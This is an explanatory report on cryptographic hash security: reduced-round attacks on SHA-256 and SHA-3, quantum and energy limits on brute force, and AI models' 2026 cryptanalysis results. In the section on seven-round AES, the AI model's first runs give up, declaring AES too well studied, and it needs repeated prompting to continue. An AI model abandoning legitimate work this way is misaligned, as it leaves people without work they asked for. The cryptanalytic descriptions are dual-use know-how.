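Web certificates moved faster than RADIUS or Git because a few browser makers could set a date and enforce it by showing users an error. The industry moved faster still in 2026, when it abandoned some public-key algorithms. Nobody can enforce a date for Git. Its developers can make SHA-256 the default but can't make GitHub support it, and a hosting site has little reason to do the work before its customers ask. *When should we release Git 3.0?* (carlson, 2025) is a reply to Blau, who asked in October 2025 what to do about Git-compatible programs and hosting sites with no plan for SHA-256. RADIUS is even harder to change because the servers and the equipment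 often come from different companies, and an administrator who requires the new protection may lock out any device that lacks it.

The table gives the dates for each use. No theoretical break of MD5 came before the practical one.

| Function and use | Theoretical break | Practical break | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5, web certificates | None | 2004 | Authorities 2009, browsers and Windows 2011–2014 |
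| MD5, RADIUS | None | 2004 | Still in use, with added protection since 2024 |
| MD5, forensics | None | 2004 | No date; SWGDE recommends moving to SHA-2 or SHA-3 |
| SHA-1, web certificates | 2005 | 2017 | Authorities 2016, browsers 2017 |
| SHA-1, US government | 2005 | 2017 | Most signatures by the end of 2013, all uses by the end of 2030 |
| SHA-1, Git | 2005 | 2017 | New default planned for Git 3.0, no date for removal |

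## How close SHA-2 and SHA-3 are to being broken

Nobody has published a theoretical or practical break of SHA-2 or SHA-3. The best published collision attack on SHA-256 covers 38 of its 64 steps, and the best ones on the SHA-3 family cover 6 of 24 rounds. A SHA-3 round changes the whole internal state, so it does much more than one step of SHA-256.

### What SHA-2 changed from SHA-1

SHA-2 is another NSA design, which NIST adopted in 2002, three years before Wang's attack on SHA-1. SHA-256 has eight 32-bit state words, a to h, where SHA-1 has five. Each step computes two new words instead of one:

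T = h + Σ1(e) + F(e, f, g) + K + w_i

new a = T + Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

new e = T + d

The old a, b and c become b, c and d, and the old e, f and g become f, g and h. F uses each bit of e to choose the corresponding bit of f or g, Maj takes the majority of three bits, and Σ0 and Σ1 each XOR three rotated copies of a word. SHA-512 has the same structure with 64-bit words and 80 steps.

These changes make local collisions longer and harder to produce. In SHA-256, a change in a passes through b, c and d, enters e, and then passes through f, g and h. This takes eight more steps, compared with five in SHA-1. Σ0 and Σ1 also turn one flipped bit into three, and the attacker has to cancel all of them.

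SHA-2 also expands the sixteen words of a block differently:

w_i = σ1(w_(i−2)) + w_(i−7) + σ0(w_(i−15)) + w_(i−16)

SHA-1 expands each message block using only XOR and a rotation, so an attacker can work out where differences will appear without knowing what the block contains. Wang's team relied on this to choose a pattern of local collisions for all 80 steps that took relatively little computation to exploit. SHA-2's expansion also uses addition, which produces carries that depend on the block's content. Its functions σ0 and σ1 each XOR three rotated or shifted copies of a word, which multiplies the number of flipped bits. Nobody has published a pattern that covers all 64 steps and takes little enough computation to use.

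*Analysis of Step-Reduced SHA-256* (Mendel, Pramstaller and colleagues, 2008) was the first study of SHA-256 to consider Wang's attacks. It showed where existing techniques stopped working and reached 18 steps with a new technique.

### Collisions in up to 38 steps of SHA-256

Later attacks on SHA-256 use a single long local collision near the start of the computation. In the 31-step attack, the two blocks differ in words w_5 to w_9, and the expansion formula makes w_16 and w_18 differ too. The attacker chooses these differences so that they cancel in the state by the end of the local collision and in the formula for w_20 to w_25. Words w_26 to w_30 then agree because they are computed only from words that agree. But the formula for w_31 includes w_16 and no other differing word, so w_31 must differ, which limits the collision to the 31 steps that use w_0 to w_30.

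Florian Mendel and colleagues published a collision attack on 31-step SHA-256 in 2013, but it required too much computation to carry out. By early 2024, other researchers had reduced the attack to 2^49.8 evaluations, but it needed storage for about 2^48 items. Li, Liu and colleagues removed the storage requirement and found a colliding pair in 1.2 hours with 64 processor threads. They presented the result in December 2024 and published it in 2025 as *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*.

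Going beyond 31 steps required a new pattern of differing words, and researchers had been constructing these patterns by hand. Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote a program to find them. Their February 2026 paper, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, describes a theoretical attack on 37 steps, the first increase in 12 years.

Three months later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, found a practical attack on 35 steps by adapting the pattern of differences from an older 39-step collision. *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2* had reported that collision in 2024, but it required a starting state chosen by the attacker. The blocks' expanded words differed at w_8 to w_12, w_16, w_17, w_24 and w_26 (Li, 2024). The 2026 attack moves every difference four places earlier. The first unavoidable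 difference after these then comes at w_35 instead of w_39, so the attack covers fewer steps, but it works from SHA-256's real starting state.

Moving the pattern one more place later adds a step but requires more computation, because more conditions must be met by chance after the sixteen free words run out. With this method the team reached 37 steps but not 38.

In June 2026, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack on 38 steps of SHA-256 that takes 2^104.3 evaluations and almost no memory. A machine that computed 10^18 digests a second would need about 790,000 years to complete it. The paper also reduced the work for a 36-step collision to 2^58.1 evaluations, about one thirty-second of what SHAttered took. That attack is feasible, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a colliding pair for 36 steps.

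| Date | SHA-256 (64 steps) | SHA-512 (80 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27 practical | |
| 2013 | 28 practical, 31 theoretical | |
| 2015 | | 27 practical |
| 2024 | 31 practical | 28 practical, 31 theoretical |
| 2025 | | 29 practical |
| February 2026 | 37 theoretical | |
| May 2026 | 35 practical | 35 practical, 37 theoretical |
| June 2026 | 36 at 2^58.1, 38 at 2^104.3 | 38 at 2^125.4, 39 at 2^178 |

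An attack that takes 2^178 evaluations counts as progress against SHA-512, where brute force takes 2^256, but would be useless against SHA-256. The June method does not beat brute force on 39 steps of SHA-256.

### How SAT solvers find the differential path

SAT solvers, which the SHAttered team used to repair part of a differential path, now do most of the work of finding one.

The researchers write a logical formula that describes the path. For each bit of each word, it records whether the bit is the same in both computations, changes from 0 to 1, or changes from 1 to 0. It also describes how each operation passes these differences on. They use the solver to look for a path with as few differences as possible in the words that are hardest to control, such as w_16 and w_18. They fix that answer, then repeat the search for the remaining words.

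Early formulas tracked only conditions on single bits, so they missed conditions that relate two bits. For example, if one input of a three-way XOR changes from 0 to 1 and the attacker wants the output to change in the same way, the other two inputs must be equal, but neither needs a particular value. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) added such conditions to the formula in *New Collision Attacks on Round-Reduced SHA-512*. The solver could then find paths with fewer of them, which reduced the work needed for a 31-step SHA-512 collision from 2^97.3 to 2^85.5. SHA-512 had been harder to attack than SHA-256 mainly because its state is twice as large. With a new pattern of differing words, the team also carried out the first practical attack on 29 steps.

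### Preimages of SHA-256

Preimage attacks on SHA-256 reach more steps than collision attacks but are barely faster than brute force. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the first preimage attacks on 46 and 47 steps of SHA-256 and on 51 steps of SHA-512. The previous records, 45 and 50 steps, had stood for a decade. The attacker splits the computation into two parts that can vary independently, computes one forwards and the other backwards, and looks for a match where they meet. The paper also improves the theoretical preimage attack on full MD5.

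The 47-step attack takes 2^255.6 evaluations instead of 2^256, which is about 24% fewer. Even the 24-step attack compared in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (Wain, 2026) takes 2^240 evaluations.

Wain's own attacks are practical. They use SHA-256's real starting state, follow its padding rules and work for any chosen digest. Against 19-step SHA-256, one processor core typically finds a matching file in about 20 seconds, after 18 seconds of preparation. Against 20 steps, the search takes about 2^46.6 evaluations, or 191 hours on a ten-core Apple computer.

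The attack treats the successive values of a as the unknowns. With 20 steps, the starting state fixes the values before the first step and the digest fixes the last eight, which leaves twelve to choose. Any choice of those twelve gives the right digest, and the attacker can calculate the block's words from them. But w_16 to w_19 must satisfy the expansion formula, and the end of the block must contain 72 bits of correct padding. Wain built on a method that another researcher, Basra, had published a month earlier. The method sets two values of e to all ones, so that F ignores one of its inputs. This removes many of the links between the equations, so the attacker can solve them one after another.

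The attacker has to satisfy the expansion formula four times for 20 steps but 48 times for the full 64. Each extra step also adds an unknown, so solutions still exist, but they become harder to find because the equations are increasingly interdependent. Wain concluded that the attacks do not threaten full SHA-256.

### Why NIST wanted a different design

After Wang's attack on SHA-1, NIST worried that somebody might extend it to SHA-2, which has a similar structure. NIST opened a public competition for a new hash function in November 2007 and received 64 entries. It chose Keccak, designed by Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche. Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012) explain the choice in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*. They thought all five finalists would have been acceptable. NIST wanted a secure, fast function that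 complemented SHA-2.

By 2012 SHA-2 had held up better than NIST had feared, and NIST still considered it secure. NIST presented Keccak as an "insurance policy" in case somebody broke SHA-2. NIST's Tim Polk argued that an attack on SHA-2 would most likely not work on Keccak, because the two designs are so different.

Keccak has no compression function with a separate expansion of the block. It is a sponge, built around a fixed, reversible scrambling of a 1,600-bit state. SHA3-256, the version with a 256-bit digest, works as follows:

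1. Pad the file, cut it into blocks of 1,088 bits, and set the state to all zeros.
2. XOR the first block into the first 1,088 bits of the state, then scramble all 1,600 bits.
3. Do the same with each remaining block.
4. Output the first 256 bits of the state.

The other 512 bits are called the capacity. The file's bits never enter them directly, and the function never outputs them. To make two computations merge partway through a file, an attacker has to make their capacity bits match, and can then correct any difference in the remaining 1,088 bits with the next block. A birthday search for 512 matching bits takes about 2^256 evaluations. Kelsey and Schneier's second-preimage attack on long files also requires matching the capacity, so it gives no advantage against SHA3-256. A 140-gigabyte file produces about 2^30 intermediate states, so matching the capacity of one of them would take about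 2^482 trials, while an ordinary second-preimage search takes 2^256.

The scrambling has 24 rounds, each with five operations. Four of them move bits around or XOR them with each other or with a constant, so an attacker can predict exactly how differences pass through them. The fifth, called χ, works on groups of five bits and flips a bit if the next one is 0 and the one after that is 1. Keccak has no additions, so it has no carries. Attacks on SHA-2 depend on choosing differences that cancel in its expansion formula, and Keccak has no such formula.

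### Attacks on reduced SHA-3

The table gives the best collision attacks, mostly from a comparison in *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026). SHAKE128 and SHAKE256 are members of the SHA-3 family that produce digests of any length. The brute-force figures for these two assume a digest long enough for full security.

| Function | Rounds attacked, of 24 | Cost | Brute force |
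|---|---|---|---|
| SHA3-224 | 5 | Practical | 2^112 |
| SHA3-256 | 5 | Practical | 2^128 |
| SHA3-384 | 4 | 2^59.64 | 2^192 |
| SHA3-384 | 5 | 2^164.11 | 2^192 |
| SHA3-512 | 4 | 2^225.29 | 2^256 |
| SHAKE128 | 6 | 2^123.5 | 2^128 |
| SHAKE256 | 6 | 2^232.29 | 2^256 |

Several of these attacks exploit symmetry within a single state. Keccak stores its state in 64-bit words, and a state is symmetric if the two halves of every word are equal. Every operation in a round preserves this symmetry except the one that adds a constant, and the constants contain few ones, so a symmetric state has some chance of still being close to symmetric after a few rounds. The attacker collects files whose states stay close to symmetric and looks for a collision among them. Because the set of such states is small, this is easier than searching all possible digests. Yan and her colleagues improved the stage that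 chooses files to reach the right starting difference, which reduced the computation needed for the five-round attack on SHA3-384 by a factor of about 98.

Preimage attacks have also fallen far short of 24 rounds. *Exploiting Output Bits and the χ Operation in MitM Preimage Attacks* describes an attack on four rounds of Keccak with a 512-bit digest that has a complexity of 2^502.8, compared with 2^512 for brute force.

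The Keccak Team, which designed SHA-3, runs a contest for attacks on weakened versions. A team from Tsinghua University and a Chinese national research centre recently found a preimage for a five-round version, using a supercomputer for a week and about 2^61 evaluations of the scrambling function. The target was much easier than SHA-3, because *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest* sets the capacity at 160 bits and requires entrants to match only 80 bits.

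SHA-3's designers, the Keccak Team, thought in 2008 that 24 rounds were too many. They chose that number because the competition called for a function that could withstand any foreseeable attack. In October 2025 they published faster versions with 12 rounds, twice as many as the best collision attack can break. Halving SHA-256's 64 steps would leave 32, fewer than the 35 for which researchers can already find collisions.

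A wide security margin is weaker evidence of safety if few people have tried to reduce it. In 2012 Chang and colleagues thought that researchers had studied Keccak in somewhat less depth than three of the other finalists. The Keccak Team now counts more published papers with attacks on Keccak than on any other unbroken hash function. This count comes from Keccak's designers and is a rough measure of effort, but the 2012 concern is now weaker.

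### Why steps do not convert into years

The collision record for SHA-256 has risen too unevenly for its rate to predict when an attack might cover all 64 steps. The record stayed at 31 steps from 2013 to the end of 2025, then reached 38 by June 2026. At the average rate since 2013, an attack would cover all 64 steps in about 48 years. At the rate between February and June 2026, when the record rose by one step in four months, it would take about nine years.

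Later steps also take more computation to attack. In practical attacks on SHA-1, each extra step multiplied the computation by about four. In the June 2026 attacks on SHA-256, each step from 36 to 38 multiplied it by about nine million. One more increase of that size would bring it to about 2^127.4, almost the same as brute force.

The current method also cannot reach the full function. Two different blocks must differ in at least one of their sixteen words, so the attacker can shift the pattern of differences only a limited distance. Even if every other condition held, the pattern behind the 35-step attack would fail by step 46. Any sixteen consecutive expanded words determine all the others, so in the full function differences must enter at least once in every sixteen consecutive steps, and a single local collision near the beginning is not enough.

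This makes it unlikely that the present attacks will suddenly extend to 64 steps, but it is little evidence against a different kind of attack. In 2005, for example, the best practical collision for SHA-1 covered 58 steps, yet Wang's irregular differential paths gave a theoretical attack on all 80 that same year.

The record also includes only published attacks, and Flame's makers kept theirs secret. When the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they said NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected but did not mention SHA-2 or SHA-3.

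### Quantum search

Brute force works even if the hash function has no weakness, and a quantum computer could do it in fewer evaluations than a classical one. Lov Grover published the basic method in 1996. The computer starts with all N possible inputs in superposition, each with the same amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of measuring that input. It then evaluates the hash function, reverses the sign of the amplitude of any input that matches the target digest, and reflects every amplitude about the average. Each repetition of these steps increases the matching input's amplitude by about 2/√N. After about 0.8 × √N repetitions, a measurement almost certainly gives the match.

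Grover's algorithm reduces the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from 2^256 evaluations to about 2^128. It can also speed up the search inside a cryptanalytic attack. In *Quantum Resource Analysis of Low-Round Keccak/SHA-3 Preimage Attack*, Rezvani Gilkolaei and Ebrahimi (2025) applied it to an attack on three-round Keccak and reduced 2^57.8 evaluations to 2^28.9.

The repetitions in Grover's search have to run one after another. If each took a microsecond, 2^128 of them would take about 10^25 years. Adding machines speeds up Grover's search less than it speeds up an ordinary search. A million quantum computers make it only a thousand times faster. To find a SHA-256 preimage within a century, with each repetition taking a microsecond, an attacker would need about 7 × 10^45 quantum computers.

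One microsecond is also optimistic, because quantum computers make frequent errors and correcting them takes many extra operations. Matthew Amy and colleagues estimated in 2016 that finding a SHA-256 preimage would take about 2^153.8 cycles of error correction on about 6,200 logical qubits, each made of many physical qubits. At one microsecond per cycle, that is about 6 × 10^32 years.

Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp adapted Grover's method to collisions in 1997. For a 256-bit digest, the attacker first hashes about 2^85 files and stores the digests. A quantum search then looks for another file whose digest matches any of them, which takes about 2^85 further evaluations. In theory, this is far fewer evaluations than the 2^128 a classical search needs.

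The quantum search loses its advantage once storage is counted. The digests would fill about 1.6 × 10^27 bytes, and the quantum computer would have to access all of them in superposition. Daniel Bernstein argued in 2009 that an attacker with that much hardware would do better with ordinary processors. If each of 2^85 processors followed its own trail of digests, as in the classical collision search, they would find a collision after about 2^43 evaluations each. Even if a processor took up a million times as much hardware as a stored digest, the classical search would need only about 2^63 evaluations per processor and would still finish before the quantum search.

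André Chailloux, María Naya-Plasencia and André Schrottenloher published a quantum method in 2017 that needs much less storage, about 2^51 digests in ordinary memory. It takes about 2^102 evaluations for a 256-bit digest. Running them one after another at a microsecond each would take about 2 × 10^17 years, more than ten million times the age of the universe.

### The energy needed for brute force

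Classical computers face a different limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

If each evaluation of a hash function erased only one bit, the 2^128 evaluations needed for a SHA-256 collision would release about 10^18 joules, which the world uses in about 14 hours. A real evaluation involves roughly 100,000 logic operations. If each of those erased a bit, the total would be about 160 years of the world's energy use. A civilisation with much more energy than ours could supply that, so thermodynamics alone does not rule out finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force.

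Today's machines are far from this limit. The best Bitcoin mining chips, which do little except compute SHA-256, use roughly 10^-11 joules per evaluation. At that efficiency, 2^128 evaluations would use as much energy as the world does in more than five million years. In 2025, all Bitcoin miners together computed about 2 × 10^21 evaluations a second. At that rate, the search would take about five billion years.

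Finding a preimage takes 2^256 evaluations. Erasing even one bit per evaluation would use about 3.3 × 10^56 joules at room temperature, nearly three trillion times the roughly 1.2 × 10^44 joules the Sun will release over ten billion years. Cooling the computer to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the present temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy needed to the lifetime output of 25 billion Suns.

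Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which could undo every operation, would not have to release this heat. Nobody has built one that could run such a search. Grover's algorithm is reversible apart from its error correction, so the main obstacle to a quantum preimage search is the time it would take.

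## What AI systems found in cryptographic algorithms in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in the proposed signature scheme HAWK and a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but several outside experts suspect 256-bit elliptic curves, which websites use for signatures and for agreeing on keys. There is no public evidence that any of these weaknesses affects SHA-2 or SHA-3.

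### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review. Nobody was yet using it to protect real data.

HAWK is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly speaking, the public key describes a simple lattice in scrambled form, and an attacker has to find the rotation that unscrambles it. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a transformation that maps the lattice onto itself, would make this easier, but they had not settled whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one.

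The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. Several copies of the model read published papers, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage fees.

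The expected work to attack HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a test target, fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack. Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but estimates for particular versions vary. For HAWK-512, whose security target was 2^128 operations, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, estimates the work at 2^108 operations at most and, speculatively, as few as 2^81.

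HAWK's users could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but the scheme's main attraction was its efficiency. PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the designers had withdrawn HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack. Candidates in NIST's competitions had also failed late before AI took part. For example, an attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier candidate. The HAWK attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, because the model combined known tools more thoroughly than the reviewers had.

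### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 encrypts data in 128-bit blocks, scrambling each one in ten rounds with a secret key. Cryptanalysts study versions with fewer rounds, as they do with hash functions. The best attacks on seven rounds use a huge table computed in advance. The attacker guesses part of the key, calculates a kind of fingerprint from the encrypted data, and looks it up in the table.

One stage of the previous best attack, from 2013, had to look up each of 256 values. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but the model found other savings, and the attack is now 200 to 800 times faster.

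The attack is still far from practical. It takes about 2^89 operations, and before that the attacker must get the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choice. A machine that encrypted 10^18 blocks a second would need 1.3 million years to encrypt that many. The full cipher also has three more rounds than the version attacked.

This result also cost about $100,000, and Mythos Preview produced it almost without help. The first runs ended with messages that AES was too well studied for there to be anything to find. A researcher replied that models tended to assume the problem was impossible and needed a good amount of prompting. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages, all urging the model to keep looking for something new and hard. Mythos Preview found the key idea at the end of those three days and finished the attack a few days later.

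Two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that the attack was correct. It needs 2^105 blocks, which is too many for anyone to run, so they couldn't check it by running it the way they could with the HAWK attack.

Anthropic also listed some preliminary results, with few details:

| Target | Version attacked | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of chosen blocks, 2^86 operations | Under 2^30 blocks, less than an hour on a desktop computer |
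| Serpent-128, a cipher | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of blocks, 2^90 decryptions | Practical |
| Salsa20, a cipher | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 10 times better |
| SHA-1 and Poseidon, hash functions | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 10 times better |

### A quantum attack on lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published several mathematical results about lattices, including a new quantum algorithm. The news caused alarm because ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures, use lattices. Both use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes the schemes faster. Anthropic's algorithm exploits this structure, while the most practical attacks ignore it, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

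For a fixed number of structured components, each of size n, the algorithm takes about n^(O(log n)) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. But this growth rate doesn't determine how many steps an attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA would take, because both fix n at 256 and the O hides constants. Setting every hidden constant to 1 gives 256^(log2 256), or 2^64, steps, which is a vast underestimate. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the two standards.

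The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, most of them academics, recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. But its members expected somebody to improve the attack soon, and could not say whether the improvements would ever extend to the versions in use. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

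### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they did not consider these "an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA advised everyone who runs or supplies systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the first reactions, including a report that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but also saw no immediate threat.

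Rumours had circulated for some time, and Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) traces many of them to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had written that AI companies were almost certainly holding back one or more "bombshells" and that some of their algorithms would break cryptosystems in use.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along, and they were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected, but they named no algorithm and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

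### Why experts suspect 256-bit elliptic curves

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a point on a curve. The key's owner calculates it by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times, and an attacker has to recover that number. The best published method for ordinary computers takes about 2^128 operations on a 256-bit curve such as P-256 and about 2^192 on the larger P-384.

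Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred the likely target from the NSA's technical advice. The NSA had told operators to check their systems for several kinds of algorithm, including all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. That covers the two common 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519. The list also included pairing-based cryptography, which mostly relies on groups of about 256 bits, but not RSA, the older public-key system. The NSA accepted P-384 or RSA with 3,072-bit keys for systems that could not yet switch to post-quantum signatures. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography code of the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He also reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because nobody had announced a big advance in building quantum ones.

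The NSA also allowed 2,048-bit RSA keys for some older systems, which strengthens the inference. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that cryptographers had rated P-256 as about equal to 3,072-bit RSA, so it should be stronger than 2,048-bit RSA. If the NSA tolerates the weaker option but flags the stronger one, it may know something new. But Garrett also offers an innocent explanation. Some old software supports nothing better than 2,048-bit RSA, while the NSA may not know of any that supports P-256 but not P-384.

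Ryan Hurst, who has worked on several migrations between cryptographic algorithms, was also less sure. He notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, so the same choices would have appeared with or without a new attack. This is a good reason not to read much into the approved list, but it doesn't explain why the NSA left short RSA keys off the list of things to look for.

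Others who may have had inside knowledge gave different hints. Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) reports that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though to cryptographers "broken" may mean only a theoretical break. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin agreed with Valsorda about the curves and took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring.

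### Deadlines for replacing P-256

The best public evidence for Valsorda's reading came a day after he published it. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), the Chrome security team announced that the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256 from 15 March 2027. Visitors to sites with certificates from these authorities will see a full-page warning. Chrome will still trust authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett takes this as a sign that P-256 is now the weaker of the two. Mozilla has also announced a move away from P-256.

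According to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026), about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key. Nearly all of these certificates will expire before the deadline, but the authorities have to issue the replacements under different keys. They have until about mid-December to switch, because certificates they issue later would still be valid in March. A website's own key may stay on P-256 for now, since breaking it would expose only that site.

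Eight years after the first theoretical attack on SHA-1, browser makers gave certificate authorities more than two years' notice to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates. This time Google gave 102 days' notice, although nobody had published an attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to replace vulnerable cryptography in their own systems several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its timetable, under which organisations should finish the most important work by the start of 2031.

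### Whether any hash function is affected

No public document identifies a hash function as affected. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for covers key agreement, signatures and certificates. NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, but named no algorithm. CIRG assessed only the lattice results.

The recommended remedy, post-quantum cryptography, replaces RSA and elliptic curves but keeps today's hash functions, so it would not fix a weakness in SHA-2 or SHA-3. NIST's post-quantum standards depend on these hash functions. ML-DSA hashes every message with SHAKE256, a member of the SHA-3 family, so a collision in SHAKE256 would make one signature valid for two messages. SLH-DSA consists almost entirely of calls to SHA-2 or SHA-3, and anyone who could find preimages for them could forge its signatures.

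If the two companies are right that their findings do not affect these standards, their models have not found practical collisions in SHAKE256 or practical preimages for SHA-2 or SHA-3. The companies' claim is weaker evidence about SHA-2 collisions, because SLH-DSA is designed to remain secure even if they are found. The companies did not mention the hash functions inside the standards, so these inferences assume that they considered them.

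Anthropic has reported progress on only two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon, and has not explained which attacks it improved. If the improvement applies to collisions in full SHA-1, it could at most reduce the cost of a collision from Leurent and Peyrin's estimate of $11,000 to a little over $1,000. Second preimages would still be far from feasible after a tenfold improvement.

### Whether language models could break symmetric cryptography

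Cryptographers classify hash functions, along with ciphers such as AES, as symmetric cryptography. JP Aumasson, who co-designed the hash functions BLAKE and BLAKE3, argued in July that language models would not break any established symmetric design or find a practical collision in SHA-3 or BLAKE3.

Aumasson's main reason is that these designs have no mathematical structure to exploit. A public-key scheme needs structure, because the owner of the secret key must be able to reverse a calculation that nobody else can. An attacker can reason about that structure, such as the symmetry in HAWK's lattice. A hash function has no secret key, and its designers try to remove every pattern. BLAKE3, for example, is a long sequence of additions, XORs and rotations. Addition and XOR each look irregular to someone analysing the other, so nobody has a simpler description of the whole. Aumasson makes an exception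 for Poseidon and similar functions, whose designers deliberately used simple algebra.

He adds that the overall constructions, such as SHA-3's sponge, have security proofs that hold if the inner function is good. An attacker therefore has to target the inner function, and nearly all known attacks on it are forms of differential cryptanalysis. People have spent thousands of hours on these, mostly without success, so he thinks a model is unlikely to discover a new class of attack. He also expects the task to be harder for a model because much of the work is running experiments and interpreting statistical biases that nobody fully understands. He thinks Mythos Preview's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be more significant than the seven-round attack it did find.

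Much of this argument would also have applied to MD5 and SHA-1. They too mix additions, XORs and rotations, yet Wang's team broke them by finding better differential paths, not by inventing a new class of attack. Finding such paths is long, careful work with a clear test of success, and computers already do much of it. A model that can run experiments for days seems well suited to the rest.

Anthropic's results also weaken the claim that people have exhausted the possible attacks. The first runs on AES ended with much the same argument that Aumasson makes, but within about a week the model had beaten a record that had stood since 2013. The LEA result is more worrying because LEA, like BLAKE3, is made of additions, rotations and XORs, and the attack on 13 rounds went from infeasible to taking less than an hour on a desktop computer. The Hacker News (2026) reported that five models tested on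 CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 cryptanalysis tasks, had each broken between six and 12 full-strength schemes. But that benchmark includes public-key schemes as well as symmetric ones, and many of its targets have received far less study than SHA-2.

So far the published results fit Aumasson's distinction fairly well. HAWK was a public-key scheme, and if Valsorda is right, so were the targets of the undisclosed attacks. The attacks on symmetric ciphers broke only shortened versions, and the one on LEA leaves 11 rounds uncovered. Aumasson's distinction is a good reason to expect public-key schemes to be broken first, but a weaker reason to think that hash functions won't be broken at all, especially as he was judging the models of July 2026. Anthropic noted that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

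### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Both sides have to argue from experience because nobody has proved that any hash function in use is secure. The existing proofs show only that the overall construction is secure if its inner function is. Some researchers have designed hash functions that are collision resistant if a certain mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. One of these functions, VSH, turned out not to resist preimage attacks.

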